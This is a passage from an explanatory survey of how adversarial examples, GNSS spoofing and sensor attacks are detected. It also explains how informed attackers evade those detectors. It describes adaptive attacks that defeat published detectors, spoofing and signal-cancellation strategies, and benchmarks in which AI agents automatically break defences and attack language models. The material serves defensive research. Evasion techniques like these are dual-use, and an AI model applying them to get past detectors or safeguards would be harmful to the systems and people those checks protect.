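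Liu and colleagues improved both methods by giving more weight to the pixels an attacker would be most likely to change, which they estimated by running attacks on the model they wanted to protect. For the larger set of numbers and the hardest attack they tried, the weighting reduced the miss rate from 9.1% to 6.6% and the false-alarm rate from 11.9% to 7.7%. The method does poorly on very small pictures, which have too few neighbouring pixels to give reliable counts.

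Unlike MagNet, these classifiers need examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each one on the same kind of attack, although in practice a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They suggest running a series of classifiers, one for each common attack, but false alarms can add up. At the weakest settings tested, their best classifiers for four attacks wrongly flagged 1.9%, 2.9%, 5.0% and 7.7% of clean pictures. Together they would flag at least 7.7%, and as many as 17.5% if no two flagged the same picture.

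Designers of motion-sensor defences face the same choice. In *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019), Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues consider attacks on a phone's gyroscope, which contains a tiny vibrating mass that sound of the right pitch can disturb. A classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones, whereas one trained only on clean readings flags anything sufficiently unusual. Neither can catch an attacker who gains full control of the sensor's output and replays readings the sensor recorded earlier, because those readings are normal even though the movement they describe is not happening now.

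### Comparing two answers

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) introduced a test of whether a classifier's output changes when a picture is "squeezed", or stripped of detail that the classifier should not need. Reducing the number of brightness levels from 256 to 32 erases small changes to many pixels. Replacing each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood erases large changes to a few pixels. Xu and colleagues also used a filter that averages similar parts of a picture.

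The test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original picture x and record the probability it gives to each label, written g(x).
2. Squeeze the picture in several ways, and run the classifier on each squeezed version.
3. For each version, add up the absolute differences between the new probabilities and the original ones.
4. Take the largest total as the picture's score, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

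If s(x) is the picture after squeezing by method s, then

score(x) = maxₛ ‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁.

The score ranges from 0, when squeezing has no effect, to 2, when the classifier moves all its confidence from one label to another.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "stop sign" and "other sign", and the defender uses only one squeezing method. For a clean picture of a stop sign, squeezing changes the probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), so the score is |0.90 − 0.88| + |0.10 − 0.12| = 0.04. For an attacked picture of the same sign, squeezing changes them from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.75, 0.25), so the score is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two pictures.

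Choosing a threshold for real pictures is harder. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds using only clean pictures, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. For handwritten digits, they set it at 0.0029, because the digits are nearly black and white and squeezing hardly affects the classifier's answer. That threshold would flag even the clean stop sign in the example. For ordinary photographs, squeezing changes the answer for many clean pictures too, so they needed a threshold of about 1.21, which would miss the attacked sign.

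Taking the largest score across the squeezing methods helps when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, since at least one method may undo the attack. It also raises the number of false alarms, because a clean picture gets its score from whichever method damages it most.

MagNet includes a similar test, which compares the classifier's probabilities for the original picture with those for the rebuilt one. This can reveal an attack even when the two pictures look almost the same. MagNet therefore tests for both unusual statistics and instability.

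### Early results on pictures

Xu and colleagues tested MagNet and feature squeezing against the same attacks. The table shows their results, except for the last row, which shows Liu and colleagues' results for the hardest attack they tried. None of the attacks was designed to evade the defence.

| Test | Pictures | Successful attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Handwritten digits | 95.6% | 0.4% |
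| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 78.8% | 0.4% |
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| MagNet | Small colour pictures | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| Feature squeezing | Small colour pictures | 61.9% | 1.3% |
| Feature squeezing | Small colour pictures | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Feature squeezing | Ordinary photographs | 85.9% | 8.3% |
| Steganalysis | Ordinary photographs | 93.4% | 7.7% |

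MagNet and feature squeezing both did much better on digits than on small colour pictures, and neither was better than the other on both. The steganalysis result is not directly comparable with the others, because its classifier was trained on the attack it had to detect. Xu and colleagues also used only 100 pictures for each attack and set aside half of all their pictures to choose thresholds, whereas Liu and colleagues tested on 10,000 pictures.

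Meng and Chen reported much higher figures for MagNet. On small colour pictures, it defeated between 76% and 100% of attacked examples, depending on the attack. But they counted an attack as defeated if MagNet either flagged the picture or rebuilt it well enough for the classifier to get it right. Xu and colleagues counted only flagged examples, and used different classifiers and a different mix of attacks. MagNet also reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 90.6% to 86.8%.

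Feature squeezing does worse against some attacks than its averages suggest. It caught only 21% of successful attacks by one of the oldest and simplest methods on small colour pictures, and 43% on ordinary photographs. Xu and colleagues suspect that this method's larger changes survived the squeezing. Mild processing can undo small changes but may leave larger ones intact, so a test for instability works best alongside one that looks for large changes.

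If one photograph in a thousand were an attack, the steganalysis test would raise about 80 false alarms for each attack it detected. These results are also out of date. Warren He and colleagues soon showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that informed attackers could defeat feature squeezing, and MagNet's designers found that its protection collapsed against an attacker who knew its parameters.

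### The shape of a navigation signal

Distortion tests have a firmer basis in satellite-navigation receivers, because engineers know what an undisturbed signal should look like. Each satellite transmits a public code, a long sequence of +1s and −1s that looks random. The receiver generates the same code, shifts it in time and measures how well it matches the incoming signal. The shift with the best match shows when the signal arrived. The match falls off equally on either side of that shift, so a graph of the match against the shift has a symmetrical peak, called the correlation peak.

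To avoid a sudden jump in position, a careful spoofer starts with a false signal that arrives in step with the true one, then gradually changes its timing and drags the receiver's estimate away. While the signals overlap, the receiver measures the sum of two peaks, which is usually lopsided. Wesson, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring*, measure this asymmetry as

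D = |ξ(−τ) − ξ(τ)| / σ,

where ξ(−τ) and ξ(τ) are the strength and phase of the match slightly before and slightly after the peak, and σ is the usual noise level. Ordinary noise makes D fluctuate near zero, while a partly overlapping false signal can make it much larger.

The spoofer could try to hide the asymmetry by changing the strength of the false signal. According to Wesson and colleagues, the distortion is significant when the false signal is between a tenth and ten times as powerful as the true one. A weaker signal would leave the peak nearly intact, but the receiver would keep following the satellite. A much stronger signal would take over the receiver, which would automatically reduce its amplification. The true signal would then sink below the noise, and the remaining peak would look symmetrical again, but the total power reaching the antenna would be abnormally high. A receiver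 that monitors both power and distortion therefore leaves the spoofer only a narrow range of signal strengths that could take it over undetected.

Neither received power nor distortion of the peak would be reliable alone. Solar radio bursts raise the received power, and so do the small jammers that some drivers carry to hide their movements. Reflections from buildings distort the peak. Wesson and colleagues' detector uses both measurements to decide whether a signal is clean, reflected, spoofed or jammed. It weighs how likely each explanation is and how harmful each mistake would be.

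Reflections are the hardest harmless cause of distortion to rule out, because a reflection, like a spoofed signal, is a second copy of the satellite's signal. But a reflection always arrives later than the direct signal and is usually much weaker. In simulations of city streets, the strongest reflection typically had less than 1% of the direct signal's power, whereas a spoofer needs at least as much power as the satellite's signal to take over the receiver reliably.

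This distinction disappears when a building blocks the direct signal, since the reflection may then be stronger. Wesson and colleagues therefore do not apply the test when the direct signal has lost more than about three quarters of its power. In the simulations, this ruled out less than 1% of moments for satellites almost overhead, but up to 90% for satellites low in the sky. The detector may therefore be of little use in a narrow street, where a driver depends heavily on navigation.

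Wesson and colleagues tested the detector on more than 25 sets of recordings, including spoofing, jamming and reflections in dense city centres. In over 900,000 separate tests, it raised an alarm for every attack and had a false-alarm rate below 0.6% for each satellite signal. If a receiver tracked ten satellites and raised an alarm whenever any of them looked suspicious, the combined rate could approach 6%. Combining the evidence from all the satellites should work better, because most spoofers have to counterfeit several signals at once.

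The attacks were recordings, so no spoofer was adjusting to the detector's response. But a spoofer who knew about the test would still face the same trade-off between power and distortion. Avoiding it would require preventing the true signal from arriving. One way is to cancel the true signal by transmitting its exact opposite, and add a false signal in its place. Wesson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could not catch a perfect version of this attack, but they consider it extremely difficult because the attacker would need to know the path to the antenna to within centimetres.

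Covering the antenna is much easier for someone who can reach it. For example, a fishing boat's owner who wants to hide where it has been can block the satellite signals and feed the receiver a false one. The detector is therefore better at protecting an honest owner from outsiders than at protecting the authorities from a dishonest owner.

### Finding an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch changes only one part of a picture, so a defender can try to find the patch and cover it up. Computed patches often contain dense, high-contrast patterns, and software can look for them by measuring the entropy of each small area. If pᵢ is the share of the area's pixels with brightness i, the entropy is

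H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Distortion detection software can measure the entropy of each area of an image, which is 0 for uniform grey and 8 bits when the pixels are spread evenly over all 256 levels. The software covers the areas with unusually high entropy and runs the object detector again. But leaves, gravel and printed text can have high entropy too, and covering them may hide part of a real pedestrian. An adversarial patch with a smoother pattern might also go undetected.

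Another method tests for instability by covering one part of the picture at a time. Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. When the cover hides the sticker, the label changes back to "stop sign", which shows where the sticker probably is. Covering an important part of an unaltered picture may also change the label, so the software adds a second cover and moves it around. If the first cover is hiding a sticker, the corrected label should stay the same wherever the second cover goes.

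Running the classifier with different parts of the picture covered can protect it even from an attacker who knows the method, if the picture has only one adversarial patch, the patch fits under a cover, and the classifier still recognises the object with any two parts hidden. The last condition often fails for small or distant objects. The method is also slow. With 36 positions for the cover, the first round alone requires 36 runs of the classifier per picture, or more than 1,000 a second for video at 30 frames per second.

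Neither method helps against adversarial camouflage, because a cover large enough to hide the pattern would hide the object too.

### Traces of machine generation

Detectors of machine-made media usually look for artefacts, traces that the generator leaves by accident. Many older image generators built a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which could leave faint, regular patterns. A detector could learn to recognise these patterns, but resizing or compressing the picture could erase them, and a new generator might leave different ones.

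Larger mistakes, such as shadows that fall in inconsistent directions, are more likely to survive compression. General-purpose AI models that accept images can look for such mistakes and explain what they find. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six of these models on 350 generated faces and 50 real photographs. The generated faces came from seven image generators that ranked among the best in December 2025.

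When models had to pick the fake from a pair of one real and one generated face, their overall mean accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was 97.9%, which GPT-5.2 achieved against some of the generators. The researchers made the faces from ordinary descriptions and did not try to evade detection, so the results provide little evidence of how well models would detect fakes from an attacker who removes the telltale mistakes.

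Choosing between two pictures is also easier than a newsroom's usual task of judging a single picture with no genuine one to compare it to. Salamon and colleagues tested single pictures too, but they had only 50 real photographs. Even a model that flagged none of the 50 as fake could have a false-alarm rate as high as 6%, so an editor relying on it might wrongly reject 60 of 1,000 genuine photographs.

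The models' explanations also need checking. Salamon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such models confidently described faults that were not in the picture. A model may also reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as detecting a logo that the generator adds in one corner, and then fail when someone crops the logo out.

To check whether Gemini relied on shortcuts, Salamon and colleagues tested it on its own pictures with and without visible logos and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Gemini's accuracy at identifying the pictures as fake was 10% lower on those with SynthID than on clean ones, possibly because adding the watermark removed some of the visible artefacts. If each group had 50 pictures, as in the main tests, the difference would be about five pictures and could easily be chance. A larger test would be worthwhile because, if the effect is real, watermarking might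 make pictures harder to recognise as fake for anyone who can't read the watermark.

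## Why distortion detectors fail against informed attackers

MagNet, feature squeezing and steganalysis caught most of the attacks in their early tests, but none of those attacks came from an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the detector. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack should be designed after the defence is fully specified. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack to test it.

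### Two conditions instead of one

Without a detector, an attacker only needs an altered picture x′ that is within distance ε of the original and that the classifier f gets wrong. A distortion detector adds the condition s(x′) ≤ τ, where s is the distortion score and τ is the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can calculate the distortion score s for any picture. Attack software normally makes many small changes and keeps those that push the classifier towards an error. It can also use s to keep only the changes that leave the picture with a clean score.

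Evading the detector as well as the classifier often requires only a slightly larger change to the picture, because a picture has so many values to adjust. Even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, counting three colours per pixel. Suppose, as a simplification, that the classifier's score and the distortion score both change in proportion to the change in the picture. Each score then has one direction in which it changes fastest. If the angle between the two directions is θ, holding the distortion score constant makes the smallest successful change larger by a factor of 1/sin θ. At 60 degrees, the change has to be 15% larger. Two unrelated directions among 3,072 values are almost always close to perpendicular, so the factor is close to 1. To make the attack much harder, the detector would have to respond to the same changes that fool the classifier. Neural networks are not this simple,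 so the actual increase has to be measured in experiments.

### Ten detectors defeated in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small colour pictures. They tried attackers who did not know about the detector, knew only its design, or knew everything about it. Attackers who knew everything defeated all ten detectors. The table gives results for four of the detectors.

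| Detector | Pictures | Attacks caught when the attacker was unaware | Change an informed attacker needed, compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" label in the classifier | Digits | 98.5% | 10% larger |
| Separate network trained on attacks | Digits | 98% | 13% larger |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Colour | 81% | 34% larger |
| Agreement between randomised versions of the classifier | Digits | 75% | 80% larger |
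| Agreement between randomised versions of the classifier | Colour | 95% | About 5 times as large |

The detector with the extra label caught nearly every attack by someone unaware of it, but none by someone who knew about it. The randomised test did best, but the changes to colour pictures were so small to begin with that they remained invisible even when made five times larger.

Some detectors failed even against unaware attackers. One compared the classifier's internal representation of a picture with its representations of genuine pictures that had the same label. For 80% of the colour pictures, the attacked version scored as more typical than the original, so no choice of threshold could have made the test work. A statistical test for differences between sets of pictures also failed to detect the attack on colour pictures, even with 10,000 in a set. Carlini and Wagner concluded that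 nobody knew of any property that all adversarial examples have and genuine pictures lack.

### Thirteen more in 2020

Designers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. One design team did not reply to the researchers, and the others accepted that the attacks worked.

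Some of the thirteen defences were detectors, while others tried to make the classifier itself more resistant. Many detectors rely on an attacked picture producing unusual values inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker can often make those values match those from a genuine picture of a different object, so the detector finds nothing unusual.

### How the original tests went wrong

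A detector can look strong when it is tested only on weak attacks. The network that took the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99% of attacks by two older, simpler methods. Carlini and Wagner tested this design against a stronger method, with an attacker who still did not know about the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of the attacks and falsely flagged 28% of clean pictures.

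An adaptive attack can also fail because its designer set it up badly. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the randomised test, they reused an approach that had worked on other detectors, and the test still detected 60% of their pictures. They worked out why the search was failing, changed its objective, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often borrow an adaptive attack from earlier work without adapting it to their own defence.

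Some defences only make adversarial examples harder to find. Attack software usually calculates which small change would most increase the classifier's error. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so small changes to the input make the classifier's output jump and the calculation gives no useful direction. A different search could still find adversarial examples, although the defence's designers had taken the failed attacks as a sign of robustness.

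A detector can appear to work because of a quirk in the dataset used to test it. One detector looked for unusual weight on the components that vary least among clean pictures. It worked well on handwritten digits because the pictures in that dataset have blank borders, which ordinary attacks disturbed. An attacker could evade it by leaving the borders unchanged, and on colour pictures the difference between clean and attacked pictures disappeared.

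Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. Another detector used a chain of tests and rejected a picture if any test flagged it. Against the stronger attack, the first test caught 62% of attacked digits but also flagged 37% of clean ones. The whole chain wrongly rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean colour pictures.

Averaging success rates over several attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the pictures, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on every picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends counting a picture as safe only if every attack fails on it.

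### A detector would imply a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt that designers could fix these failures by finding a better test. He proved that a robust detector could, in principle, be turned into a classifier that labels attacked pictures correctly, which researchers had struggled for years to build.

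The theorem concerns a system that either labels a picture or rejects it. For a picture x with the correct label y, it has three premises:

1. The system labels the unaltered picture x correctly and does not reject it.
2. For every altered picture within distance ε of x, the system either answers y or rejects the picture.
3. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from one picture to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

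It follows that we can construct a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every altered picture within ε/2 of x. Given an altered picture x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that picture.

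Any label from step 1 must be correct by the second premise, since x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 always finds a picture the system accepts, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. If the search finds a different picture first, that picture is also within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality it is within ε of x, so the system must label it y.

For example, suppose a detector resists all changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. If an attacker changes each pixel by up to 4 levels, the new classifier searches within 4 levels of the changed picture, so it stays within 8 levels of the original. If the premises hold for 90% of pictures, the new classifier labels at least 90% of pictures correctly.

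The same idea applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two wrong copies or correct one. A code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct, but both depend on how much the valid messages differ from each other.

The classifier is too slow to use in practice, because for a picture with 3,072 values, each of which can move by up to 4 levels either way, it must search about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr also proved a converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a similarly slow detector robust at ε.

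### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a quick way to judge a claim about detection. Subtracting the detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% gives the lowest robust accuracy that the designers have implicitly claimed. For one detector for small colour pictures, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies at least 56% accuracy against changes of up to 4.0 units. By the theorem, there would be a classifier with 56% accuracy against changes of up to 2.0 units, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

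He checked fourteen published detectors, and the claims made for twelve of them implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One of the twelve was feature squeezing, whose results on ordinary photographs implied a robust accuracy of at least 67%, when the best classifier reached 54%. None of the designers had claimed such a breakthrough, and most had tested only fixed attacks.

In one case, the designers claimed to detect changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could usually turn a 3 into a genuine 8, which a detector should accept.

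### What the theorem does not rule out

Robust detectors may still be possible. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so a robust classifier can presumably exist, and a designer who had built a robust detector could claim to have solved robust classification too. The theorem only means that a claim of robust detection deserves as much scrutiny as a claim of robust classification.

The comparison with existing classifiers also assumes that a slow classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. If enormous amounts of computing could make a classifier robust, a good detector might exist without implying anything surprising. Tramèr cites evidence that classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing, but he does not prove this. His figures for the best classifiers are also several years old, so a detector that seemed implausible then might seem less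 so compared with newer classifiers.

The theorem does not cover adversarial patches because their size does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose one patch in the top left corner turns picture A into B, and another in the bottom right turns B into C. A and C then differ in two separate places, so no single patch could turn A into C. The search in step 2 could therefore reach pictures for which the detector's guarantee does not hold.

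The theorem concerns detectors that resist every change up to a certain size. A detector that falls well short of this standard may still stop attackers who lack the skill, information or attempts needed to find a change that works.

### Attacks by AI agents

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. Few people had the skill to build one, which gave defenders some protection. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could build these attacks.

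One benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent (a language model that can run programs and revise its work) received the code for a defence and 1,000 pictures to alter. It succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The strongest agent on the course exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of 24. On the real code, the same model broke 6 of 51 defences according to the text and results table, but 9 according to a chart caption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more of the real defences (11). In the final version, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and that a group of agents together broke 87% and 37%.

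The low success rates against real code should not reassure defenders, because most of the failures happened before the agent had mounted a proper attack and reflect messy code more than strong defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could work with, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of a software library. But some of the successes may also be less impressive than they look. The models may have seen published attacks on several of these defences in training, and some of the implementations may be weaker than their designers' best versions.

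No scores seem to have been published for 2026 models, and the newest model in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the researchers' collection of attack records, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have since become much better at tasks such as getting old research code to run. Current models very likely break more than 37% of the real defences, but how many more is unknown.

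Evidence from related tasks supports this. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents wrote new algorithms that beat more than thirty published ones at attacking language models. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) used agents to combine and tune known attacks on image classifiers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, automated attackers succeeded against language-model agents in at most 1% of cases on the first attempt, but in 8% to 19% when they had 15 rounds to adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that designers of defences for language models still typically make the mistake of testing them against fixed or weak attacks.

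### Guarantees against patches

One alternative to detection tests is a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer for a particular picture. Knowing how the defence works does not help an attacker who stays within those limits.

Certified defences against adversarial patches have done fairly well. PatchCleanser, published by Princeton researchers in 2022, works by covering parts of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, it classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly. For 62.1% of all the pictures, it guaranteed the correct answer against any single square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. Better classifiers have probably raised these figures since.

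The guarantee holds only up to the stated size. A poster that covers 1% of a camera's view from 20 metres away covers about 4% from 10 metres, so an approaching car would lose the guarantee at close range, where it matters most.

Guarantees against small changes spread over the whole picture are weaker. Tramèr cites a certified detector that guaranteed a correct label or a rejection for only 37% of small colour pictures when an attacker could change each value by up to 8 of 255 levels. A certified classifier guaranteed a correct label for 39% when the attacker could change each value by up to 4 levels, which is close to what we would expect from his theorem.

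### The limits of printing and projection

Most of the attacks in these studies altered digital files, where an attacker can set every pixel exactly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control. Printers can't reproduce every colour, the camera blurs fine detail, and the picture changes with distance, angle and light. A subtle pattern that fools both the classifier and the detector in a digital file may therefore fail against both on the road.

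Changes in distance, angle and lighting make physical attacks harder, but an attacker can plan for them by choosing a pattern that works on average across many simulated conditions. Tramèr and colleagues describe this averaging as a standard technique. Physical attackers also avoid the tight limit on ε that makes digital attacks difficult, because a sticker or projected figure can be visible as long as it looks harmless or stays up for long enough.

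Physical limits protect a detector best when they force the attacker to leave one of two kinds of evidence. The satellite-navigation test of Wesson and colleagues works this way because the true signal keeps arriving during the attack. A camera pointed at an adversarial sticker, by contrast, has no unaltered copy of the scene to compare with its image.

### Secrecy and randomness

Defenders can keep the detector secret. Carlini and Wagner tested this defence against attackers who knew the type of detector but not its trained parameters. The attackers trained a substitute on separate data, found pictures that fooled it, and tried them on the real detector. This worked 98% of the time against a classifier with an extra "attack" label.

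The attackers needed larger changes when they lacked full knowledge, averaging 5.3 units compared with 2.26. Without any detector, the averages were 5.1 and 2.05. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from hiding the classifier, and the secret detector increased the change needed by only about 4%.

Secrecy may still stop some attackers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studies nine defences against less informed attackers, noting that a defence could hold against them even if it fails against a fully informed one. But secrets leak, and a trained detector is harder to replace than a cryptographic key. If an attacker obtains a copy, the defender has to train a new detector that differs enough for the old attacks to fail.

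Randomness is more promising because the defender can renew it for every picture. An attacker who knows exactly how the system works still does not know which random version will examine the input. This is why the randomised test forced attackers to make changes about five times as large on colour pictures. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. But an attacker can look for a change that fools most of the random versions at once, and Carlini and Wagner found such changes. Randomness therefore helps only to the extent that the versions have different weaknesses.

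### Making attacks more expensive

A detector that an expert can defeat may still be worth having if it makes attacks unprofitable. Most fraudsters are not experts, and several of the ten detectors caught nearly all attacks by people who didn't know about the detectors.

The value of an imperfect detector depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past it, independently of the others. An attacker with three attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a hundred has a 99% chance. A bank that locks an account after three failed face checks therefore gets far more protection from the same detector than a website that allows unlimited uploads. Limiting attempts does not help against an attacker who can practise privately on a copy of the detector.

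The cost of designing an attack is also falling. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Even if an attack took a thousand such attempts to develop, it would cost less than $4,000. The attack might then work against every car or phone with the same software, so the cost per victim could be close to zero. Work that an attacker must repeat for each attack, such as standing at the roadside with a projector or opening a new bank account, is a more dependable deterrent.

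## What agreement between sensors can prove

Unlike a distortion test on a single input, comparing sensors forces an attacker to make at least two of them give compatible false readings of the same scene at the same time. How much protection this gives depends on how the software combines the readings, how many sensors the attacker can reach, and whether one method can produce false readings in several of them.

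### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, one model receives the data from all the sensors and makes a single decision. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a later step combines the detectors' outputs. Many systems fall in between and combine features that separate networks extract from each sensor's data.

Early fusion can find a pedestrian whom no single sensor shows clearly, for example by combining a blurred shape in the camera picture with a few LiDAR points. But the model learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, and an attacker may find an input for one sensor that outweighs the rest. Late fusion loses faint evidence because each detector passes on only what it detects, but it produces separate results that the software can compare.

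Redundancy means having more sensors than the task needs, so that a car can still measure the distance to an obstacle after one sensor breaks. Redundancy reveals deception only if the software also checks whether the readings are consistent with each other.

### Accuracy and security

Engineers usually combine sensors to reduce random errors. If n sensors measure the same distance with independent errors of variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n, so four sensors halve the typical error. A deliberately false reading, however, can shift the average by any amount. If three sensors report 10, 11 and 21 metres, the average is 14 metres, but an attacker who changes the 21 to 1,011 raises the average to 344 metres.

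Practical fusion software gives more weight to the sensors it treats as more precise, which can help an attacker who knows the weights. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that sends false satellite signals only when those signals can override more reliable sensors.

Fusion designed to withstand an attacker assumes that up to f of the n sensors may report anything, and that one person who knows the method chooses all the false readings. A simple method is to take the median. If three sensors report 10, 11 and 21 metres, the median is 11, and no single false reading can move it outside the range of the two correct ones. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) instead averages every subset of n − f sensors and measures how far the readings in each subset lie from their average. In the example, 10 and 11 agree most closely, so the estimate is 10.5.

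### Marzullo's intervals

Some sensors report a range instead of a single number. A sensor that measures 10 metres with an error of up to 1 metre reports the interval [9, 11], which contains the true distance if the sensor is working correctly. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, gave a method for combining such intervals. If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value, so the software can rule out any value that lies in fewer than n − f intervals. It returns the range from the smallest to the largest remaining value.

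Suppose three sensors report [9, 11], [10, 12] and [20, 22], and the engineer assumes that at most one sensor is false. The true distance must then lie in at least two of the intervals. Only the values from 10 to 11 do, so the result is [10, 11], which is narrower than any of the three readings. The third interval does not overlap the result, so the software can conclude that the third sensor is false.

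A subtler attack does more damage. Suppose the true distance is 10.5 metres and the attacker makes the third sensor report [10.9, 12.9]. The first two intervals overlap from 10 to 11, and the last two from 10.9 to 12. The result doubles in width to [10, 12]. It still contains the true distance, but the false sensor goes undetected because all three intervals overlap between 10.9 and 11. Software that returned only this common overlap would report a very precise but wrong distance.

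If two sensors falsely report [20, 22] and the third correctly reports [9, 11], the method returns [20, 22] and identifies the only correct sensor as false. If the method allowed for two false sensors, a value would need to lie in only one interval, and the result would be [9, 22], which contains the true distance but is too wide to be useful.

A majority of the sensors must therefore be correct (n ≥ 2f + 1). Each end of the result then lies in at least one correct interval. That interval also contains the true value, so the end can be no farther from it than the interval's width.

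Marzullo also proved a stronger guarantee, that the result is no wider than some correct sensor's interval if fewer than a third of the sensors are false. This limit is needed because a false sensor may exaggerate its uncertainty. If the third sensor in the example reports [9, 12], the result is [9, 12], which is wider than either correct interval. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

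In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a proof-checking program to confirm that the result always contains the true value if at most f sensors are false. He also explained that a tiny change in one reading can make the result jump. In the example, the result is [10, 12] if the false interval starts at 11.99, but [10, 11] if it starts at 12.01, because it then misses [10, 12]. A jump like this could jolt a vehicle's controls.

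An alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids the jump. With one false sensor allowed, it takes the second-largest lower limit and the second-smallest upper limit, which gives [10, 12] in both cases. The drawback is a wider interval when the false reading is obvious.

### Sensors that measure different things

A vehicle may have one sensor for its position and another for its speed, and these can't be compared directly. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that much the same bound applies if the defender knows how the quantities affect each other over time. They studied secure state estimation, the task of working out a system's true state when some of its sensors are false. Their model is

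x[t+1] = A·x[t]

y[t] = C·x[t] + e[t].

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, and A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The p sensor readings are in y, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is what the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker may add anything to the readings of up to q sensors, but can't change which sensors they attack.

If an attacker can falsify up to q sensors, the defender can always recover the state if and only if any two possible states would eventually produce different readings in more than 2q sensors. Suppose instead that two states differ only in the readings of 2q sensors. The attacker could make half of these sensors fit the false state while the other half fit the true one, and the defender could not tell which half was false.

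There are only p sensors, so q must be less than p/2. A system with three sensors can tolerate at most one false sensor, and a system with five can tolerate at most two. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach this maximum, in the sense that a system with randomly chosen numbers in A and C reaches it with probability one.

But engineers don't choose these numbers at random, and some ordinary designs fall short of the maximum. Suppose a cart has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and rolls at a constant speed. If the position sensors disagree by a steady 5 metres, the speed sensor can't show which is wrong, because the cart's speed is the same wherever it is. This three-sensor system therefore can't tolerate even one false position sensor. A controller that steers the cart towards a fixed point would make its speed depend on its position, so the speed sensor could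 help identify the false reading. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a suitable controller can often raise a system to the maximum in this way, provided that the controller receives correct readings.

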